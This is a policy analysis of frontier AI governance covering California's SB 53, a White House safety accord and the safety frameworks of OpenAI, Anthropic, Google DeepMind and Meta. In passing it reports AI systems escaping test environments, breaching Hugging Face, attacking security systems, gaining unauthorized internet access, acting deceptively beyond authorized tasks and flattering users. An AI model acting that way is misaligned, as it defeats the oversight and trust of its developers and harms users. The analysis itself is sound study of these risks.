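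Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. In that incident, an OpenAI system acting autonomously breached Hugging Face, which set off a wave of concern about AI safety in 2026.

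A lower threshold might not have brought the incident under SB 53, however, because a break-in at another company could easily fall outside all four of the law's categories of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

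#### Other possible triggers

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a typical industry suggestion, but a lower threshold will go out of date too.

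Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might stay useful for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea as a way to pace development, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A legal trigger based on loss would therefore miss dangerous skills that a model acquired during reinforcement learning.

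Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but a company can only run them on a model that already exists. SB 53 orders California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favor ones that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These criteria count against capability tests and also against computing power, which is hard for outsiders to verify because companies usually keep the figures secret.

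The EU partly avoids the problem of relying on a fixed threshold because the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Giving a state agency the power to designate models would probably help more than setting another fixed threshold.

The trigger is a real drawback of separation, because the law's coverage can lapse as training becomes more efficient. A general duty of care covering every product and every kind of harm would avoid this problem, but it would mostly operate through lawsuits after the harm, which is little use against an engineered pandemic. In the statute's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary.

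### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's ceiling is 3 percent.

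In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. The judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. The settlement came to about $3,000 per book for roughly half a million books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so in theory a jury could have awarded about $75 billion.

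A company that ignored SB 53 for a year might publish no framework, release one model without a transparency report, skip four quarterly summaries and hide an incident. If a court treated each of these seven failures as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement was about 214 times as large.

| Exposure | Who can sue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pirated books | Rightsholders, including in class actions | Up to $150,000 per work; Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
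| Breaching the companion-chatbot law | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Failing to mark AI-made content | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |
| Breaching SB 53's publishing and reporting duties | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation |

Even a labeling violation can cost as much as the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* sets a penalty of 5,000 dollars a day, so a violation that continues for 200 days costs a million dollars. The daily amount is fixed, while a court can set the SB 53 penalty anywhere below the cap.

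A lawyer ranking these exposures would put copyright first, injuries to chatbot users second and SB 53 near the bottom. Consistent with that ranking, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The ranking compares different things, though. Anthropic paid for something it had already done, while SB 53 penalizes missing documents, false statements and broken promises. If a model killed 50 people, their families could still sue under other laws, and their claims might exceed any amount in the table. A lawyer would discount that loss heavily because it is unlikely and because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

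The low penalty probably won't lead many companies to skip the paperwork, since publishing a framework costs little and omitting one is embarrassing. The danger is that they will publish one with little substance. A legal department that ranks its work by financial exposure has reason to assign its best people to the origin of training data and spend only a few hours checking whether the biology tests behind a published summary were sound. This favors separate staff, or at least keeping catastrophic risk out of any ranking by dollars. A separate statute with such a small penalty does little by itself to protect the work on catastrophic risk.

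For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 10 million dollars if that computing power cost 100 million. The bill's failure suggests that a separate catastrophic-risk law became possible only once the penalties were small.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

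1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are supposed to keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
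4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This resembles the three lines model, and comes close to the roles in Commitment 8 of the EU Code.

The accord had no deadlines until December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

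The four layers and five commitments all concern model safety, and none deals with copyright, training-data disclosure, content labels or chatbot users. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, helps lead the task force. But Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would pursue people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the Commission.

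#### Did the narrow scope make agreement possible?

The list of signatories is the best evidence that the accord's narrow scope helped companies agree to it. Meta had refused the whole EU Code, and xAI had accepted only its safety chapter, yet both signed the accord. Several of the six signatories face copyright suits and would have been reluctant to sign anything that touched on training data. A broader accord might have stalled, as talks in Congress have, where House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and its text mentions that the measures could one day become law.

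But the accord was voluntary as well as narrow, and signing required almost nothing of companies. SB 53 is just as narrow, yet trade groups including TechNet took an "oppose unless amended" position on it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, although some may not have had time to respond to late changes. Amazon and Microsoft signed all three chapters of the EU Code but not the accord, perhaps because nobody invited them. This suggests that companies signed the accord more because it was not legally binding than because it was narrow.

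#### Is it too weak to matter?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms partly as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the danger.

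The outside audit is the most valuable commitment, because SB 53 only requires a company to explain its approach to using third parties. It is also the vaguest, since the accord defines neither who may audit nor what independence means (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the worst risks. Desai's firm sells such audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound.

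A new internal team may not help much either if executives can overrule it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI already had people who saw the problem, but they could not slow the work down.

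Still, the accord could matter more than its critics think, because public promises have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Consumer protection law, which the accord leaves out, lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that announced an outside auditor and never hired one could face action under either law.

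## OpenAI's two safety documents and its reorganized safety team

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published two documents on catastrophic risk. It introduced the first, its own safety framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025 as the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out on 28 May 2026 and covers what California's SB 53 and the EU Code require.

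When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document, it called the first the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The second applies the relevant parts of the first to particular legal duties. OpenAI therefore keeps catastrophic risk separate from copyright, training-data summaries and consumer protection, on which neither document sets rules. Within catastrophic risk, it also keeps its own standards separate from the legal ones.

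### Which risks each document covers

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two groups. It tests for the "Tracked Categories" at every covered release and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The "Research Categories" are capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously, or that matter mainly because they could weaken its other safeguards.

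| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named, but the tiers mostly describe biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control, such as resisting shutdown | Several Research Categories | Three tiers, still exploratory |
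| Manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Included, without tiers |
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in one incident |

The first version of the Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion. The 2025 revision required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and chose to address it through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

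The legal document does include manipulation, one of the four risks the EU Code requires companies to address. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, for example through election interference. The Code requires tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI sets none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The published document only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so the AI Office may have received more.

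OpenAI's argument for monitoring is reasonable, because an influence operation shows up in the behavior of many accounts, which a laboratory test of one model would miss. However, monitoring after release cannot inform the decision to release. Without a tier for manipulation, it is also hard to see what result would make OpenAI hold a model back.

The two documents also set different thresholds for how bad a harm must be to count. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and cost 5 billion dollars would be a catastrophe under the legal document but would fall short of "severe harm" under the internal one. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the internal threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is the crowding-out argument applied within safety work, since staff would have less time for the worst harms if the framework covered every serious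 one. The difference has little effect on most tests, because a model's capabilities trigger the safeguards, and the two documents describe the most dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in nearly the same words.

### How the documents can drift apart

Because the wording matches, one set of biological or cyber tests can currently serve both documents, but the documents differ on loss of control. In the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. The legal document's top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide what it is doing from monitors. A model that sped up research fivefold for several months, but whose reasoning was still easy to monitor, would reach the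 top level in the Preparedness Framework but might not in the legal document.

Different people also control changes to the two documents. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for EU compliance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the chief executive. OpenAI reviews each document at least once a year, but nothing requires it to coordinate the two reviews.

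Differences between the two documents could cause trouble because the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the internal one, the Preparedness Framework, for the details of how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI has been planning to revise that framework since August 2026. If the legal department doesn't update the legal document at the same time, regulators could be reading about a procedure OpenAI no longer follows.

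Keeping the documents separate still has advantages. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its published framework, which gives lawyers a reason to promise only what the company is sure to deliver. A separate document lets the safety staff set stricter rules and change them quickly. For example, it requires OpenAI to stop developing any model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it never plans to release the model. The legal document has no rule this strict, and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has released.

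The Preparedness Framework also has no computing threshold, so it covers capable models that SB 53 might miss.

This makes the strictest promises harder to enforce. Laws against false statements give them some legal force, but a regulator could more easily punish a breach of the document that OpenAI has designated as its legal framework.

OpenAI avoids some duplication in handling incidents. One plan covers a broad range of AI safety incidents, although a separate cybersecurity plan may cover some that OpenAI has to report. Under the first plan, staff investigate a suspected incident and then check whether a particular law requires a report. This seems sensible, because an engineer dealing with an emergency shouldn't first have to work out which statute applies.

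### From the first test to the board

The Preparedness Framework sets out a release decision in roughly these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
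3. If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger protection.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

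The Safety Advisory Group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, cannot "filibuster".

That makes the board committee the only check outside management. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had often asked for more information before its final review. The campaign regards this as limited evidence that the committee does its job. That seems fair, since the testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but not how many risky releases it let through.

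OpenAI's chief executive therefore receives separate advice on catastrophic risk but makes the final decision, and presumably also hears about legal exposure, competition and revenue through other channels. The framework limits how far the chief executive can trade these against safety, because OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its protections stay stronger than the rival's.

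### The overly flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after revising the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

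OpenAI traced the problem to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release missed the model's flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

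OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for flattery, put more weight on hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and give feedback.

The Preparedness Framework was very unlikely to catch this update, because flattery falls outside its Tracked Categories. Keeping the persuasion category probably would not have helped either, because the update made the model agree with people rather than making it better at changing their minds.

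In one respect, the case supports managing consumer harms and catastrophic risks together. Flattery is closer to a consumer harm than to a catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by adding it to the safety review. This is the milder kind of combined decision, in which a failure in either area can stop a release.

But supporters of separation fear this kind of mistake, in which good numbers outweighed the unease of a few experts. Warnings about catastrophic risk may also come from a few specialists worried about something that no test measures.

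A later case suggests that the checks remained incomplete. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This time the company found the problem before a public release, which is an improvement, although an unreleased model can still do damage.

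### The reorganization of July 2026

In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work behind the Preparedness Framework, including threat models and capability tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job was in Safety Systems, the company's main safety organization.

The Hugging Face breach took place in early July 2026, when a research model got out of its test environment. News of a reorganization at OpenAI broke on 10 July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes how Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI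 had put its safety organization under a research leader.

The change fits awkwardly with Commitment 8 of the EU Code. In the model arrangement that is sufficient under Commitment 8, the executive who monitors systemic risk runs neither research nor products, whereas Glaese's title covers both research and safety. OpenAI could meet the requirement by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, and companies may depart from the model arrangement if they have good reason. The published legal document names the boards responsible but no executive for the monitoring role.

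#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

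OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw it. Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, so the dispute is partly about whether a group organized that way still counts as a team.

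Constantin objected that no single team now looked at all the dangers together. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group do. The company needs someone to do this because the dangers interact. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards, compromising its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and a biology specialist working separately could each underestimate that danger.

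The dispute is also an early example of drift. The legal document, then less than three months old, lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it. In its denial, OpenAI mentioned three subject leaders and a head of safety, but no head of preparedness.

### Pauses and a shelved release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

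The Astra case is the best evidence for keeping a separate internal document. OpenAI had already written down what Critical meant and what should follow, so the rule could take effect before the company was certain that Astra had reached that level. The response was narrower than a full halt, since work that met the new security requirements continued.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Few compliance departments could get such an expense approved. People who understand model training probably have to make the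 case for it, which is an argument for having safety staff close to research.

OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, reported that the company considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In its own post, OpenAI described the plan more mildly, as building on the framework and going beyond it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. By August 2026, it could no longer rule out that level for Astra and had not yet updated the framework.

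OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In one test, designed after the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This evidence is useful, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough, and it wanted to release the model.

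A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. After its monitoring detected a research model gaining limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

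The shelved release weakens the simplest objection to putting safety under research, because a poor safety result delayed a product even though the safety organization already reported to a research executive. The objection still has some force, since outsiders cannot see how close the decision was or how many weaker warnings OpenAI overruled.

### Safety cases and reviews

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration and doubted it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, but it thought companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier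 reinforcement learning run.

By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
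- **Internal use:** Employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.
- **Release:** Outside users get the model after further tests, and for the most capable models outside parties run tests as well. After release, OpenAI also investigates misuse.

This moves scrutiny earlier. Under the Preparedness Framework, most of the formal process leads up to a release, and only a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards against misuse during development. The model behind the July incident was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The July model was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review tied to the next release could easily have come too late.

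The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The group also settles disagreements about whether to publish an incident. OpenAI has not given it a veto over the chief executive, so the new reviews mainly give the group more opportunities to advise.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Two days later California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

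### Which kind of integration?

People have described several of these changes as integrating safety or dismantling it, but none of the 2026 changes combined catastrophic risk with copyright, transparency or consumer obligations.

| Change | What OpenAI combined or separated |
|---|---|
| Behavior problems can block a release (May 2025) | Combined some consumer harms with the safety review |
| Safety teams report to a research executive (July 2026) | Combined the management of safety and research |
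| Separate leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risk (July 2026) | Divided responsibility for catastrophic dangers by subject, though the leaders share one head |
| Training pauses (August to October 2026) | Neither; OpenAI changed the pace of its work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (September 2026) | Neither; a poor result on alignment was enough to delay a release |
| Safety reviews between stages (November 2026) | Kept safety approval distinct and moved it earlier |

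So the reorganization is relevant to whether safety staff keep enough independence when they work for the people whose models they are supposed to check. It offers little direct evidence on whether copyright lawyers and biosecurity specialists should work in the same office.

The order of events proves very little about the effects of the reorganization. The reorganization did not cause the Hugging Face breach, which happened first. The breach may have hastened the reorganization, or OpenAI may have planned the change months earlier. The pauses came after safety moved under research, but the new structure may not have caused them. OpenAI's models had also become much better at hacking, the breach had alarmed the public, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have led to more caution under the old structure too.

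There is also no comparison company that had the same models and the same incident but did not reorganize its safety teams. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI, which has more reason to publicize a pause than a warning it ignored.

One such warning did become public when the *New York Times* reported staff concerns about cybersecurity. Staff raised them months before the breach, when safety did not yet report to Glaese and, by either side's account, the Preparedness team was still intact. Executives pressed ahead even though OpenAI had a dedicated team for catastrophic risk.

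## Who decides about which risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Like OpenAI, these four companies leave decisions about catastrophic risk to senior managers. They differ in how much of the process they have published and in when lawyers and product reviewers join it. Microsoft comes closest to managing catastrophic risk and its other AI risks in one program, while Anthropic's written policies separate them the most.

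### Anthropic: two officers and a separate legal document

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Under the policy, staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also checks whether major contracts comply with the policy and whether the work has enough resources.

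The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the version of the policy in force in 2025 had the company take decisions to the board and the Trust before moving forward. Since then, the Trust has gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

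Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations alone. Each Risk Report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Catastrophic risk has its own document and officer at Anthropic, but the company's decision-makers still weigh it against benefits and competition.

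#### The policy and the compliance framework

Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, so it handles legal duties in a separate document. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and described the older policy as voluntary and as its view of best practice.

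Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. A Risk Report can cover more than these thresholds. OpenAI paused work on a model in 2026 because of the danger of cyberattacks. A company that moves legal duties out of its main safety document to sharpen its focus may also move out a danger that later proves important.

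Anthropic's voluntary policy is broader than SB 53 in other ways. It has no computing threshold and covers every publicly released model, whereas SB 53 apparently does not cover most of the 2026 Claude models. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, while Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

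Any Anthropic employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The copyright lawyer whom SB 53 leaves out could therefore report the dangerous virology archive under that promise, if the archive counted as a breach of the policy.

Anthropic's policy does not name anyone responsible for copyright or consumer claims. It says only that the company's usage rules and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. Lawyers presumably check a model before release, but the chief executive is the only person in the policy who would clearly hear about both catastrophic risk and these claims.

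#### Deadlines inside a safety team

Anthropic's record of past changes contains some direct evidence on crowding out. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between required comprehensive tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

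A frequent, measurable duty crowded out deeper work in a team that handled only catastrophic risk and had no copyright or consumer duties. This suggests that separate staff are not enough to prevent such crowding out. The evidence comes from a company explaining why it relaxed its own rule, so it deserves some caution.

Anthropic also sets public deadlines for its safety work, which is one way to keep other work from crowding it out. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, because the work needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

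### Google DeepMind: two councils and a launch forum

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two internal councils, according to its *Responsibility & Safety*. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI Principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

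The councils divide the work by how extreme the danger is, but they work closely together. Presumably, a project that raised fairness questions would go to Ibrahim and King, and the question of whether a future model could escape its monitors would go to Legg. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the AGI Safety Council as analyzing risks and recommending safety measures, and the general council also advises research and product teams.

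According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), another body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves new models for release, while products built on them go through centralized expert risk reviews and several forums for applications. The AGI Futures Council includes members of Alphabet's board but only makes recommendations.

Google therefore reviews a model once on its own and again as part of a product. Consumer harms probably get the most attention in the product review, where staff know who the users are. This suits risks that depend on the product, such as those of a chatbot for children. It is less clear who would catch a severe danger that appeared only when a product team gave an approved model new tools.

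Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds little detail about who decides. Before a general release of a model with dangerous capabilities, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify this function, though it may be the Launch Review forum. The one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation.

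The governance section is new, but Google is now less specific about who might approve plans for responding to dangerous capabilities. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall, but criticizes the governance section as thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgment.

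The framework sets a minimum, and Google's other reviews may lead to stricter safeguards. It also lets Google accept weaker protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if Google judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind also tests for harmful manipulation under this framework, alongside weapons and cyberattack. It looks for models that can systematically manipulate people in conversation and could cause harm on a severe scale. Consumer protection and catastrophic risk overlap most on manipulation, since the same skill could mislead one customer or a whole electorate. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation.

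### Meta: a safety framework beside product reviews

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, had three stages: "plan," "evaluate and mitigate," and "decide." A centralized review process brought the findings to senior decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had not made clear who those people were.

In April 2026 Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Meta tested the model Muse Spark under it and published the results in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the decision-makers.

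During development, these two coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. The review confirmed that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements and ended in agreement on how widely to release the model. Among the four companies, this is the clearest published account of lawyers and safety staff meeting before a release.

Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, has a conflict of interest because he also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the models, according to his company profile. The arrangement in the EU Code avoids this overlap, but Meta has not signed the Code.

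#### One report, two standards of evidence

Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower after them. To support these ratings, it published detailed results, including a biology test in which the released system refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, compared with 59 to 95 percent for three rivals.

Meta gave no figures on content safety, which covers much of what consumer law addresses. It reported only that it had set internal limits, informed partly by how competing systems performed, and had met them. Readers can therefore check Meta's reasoning about biological weapons much more closely than its reasoning about content harmful to ordinary users.

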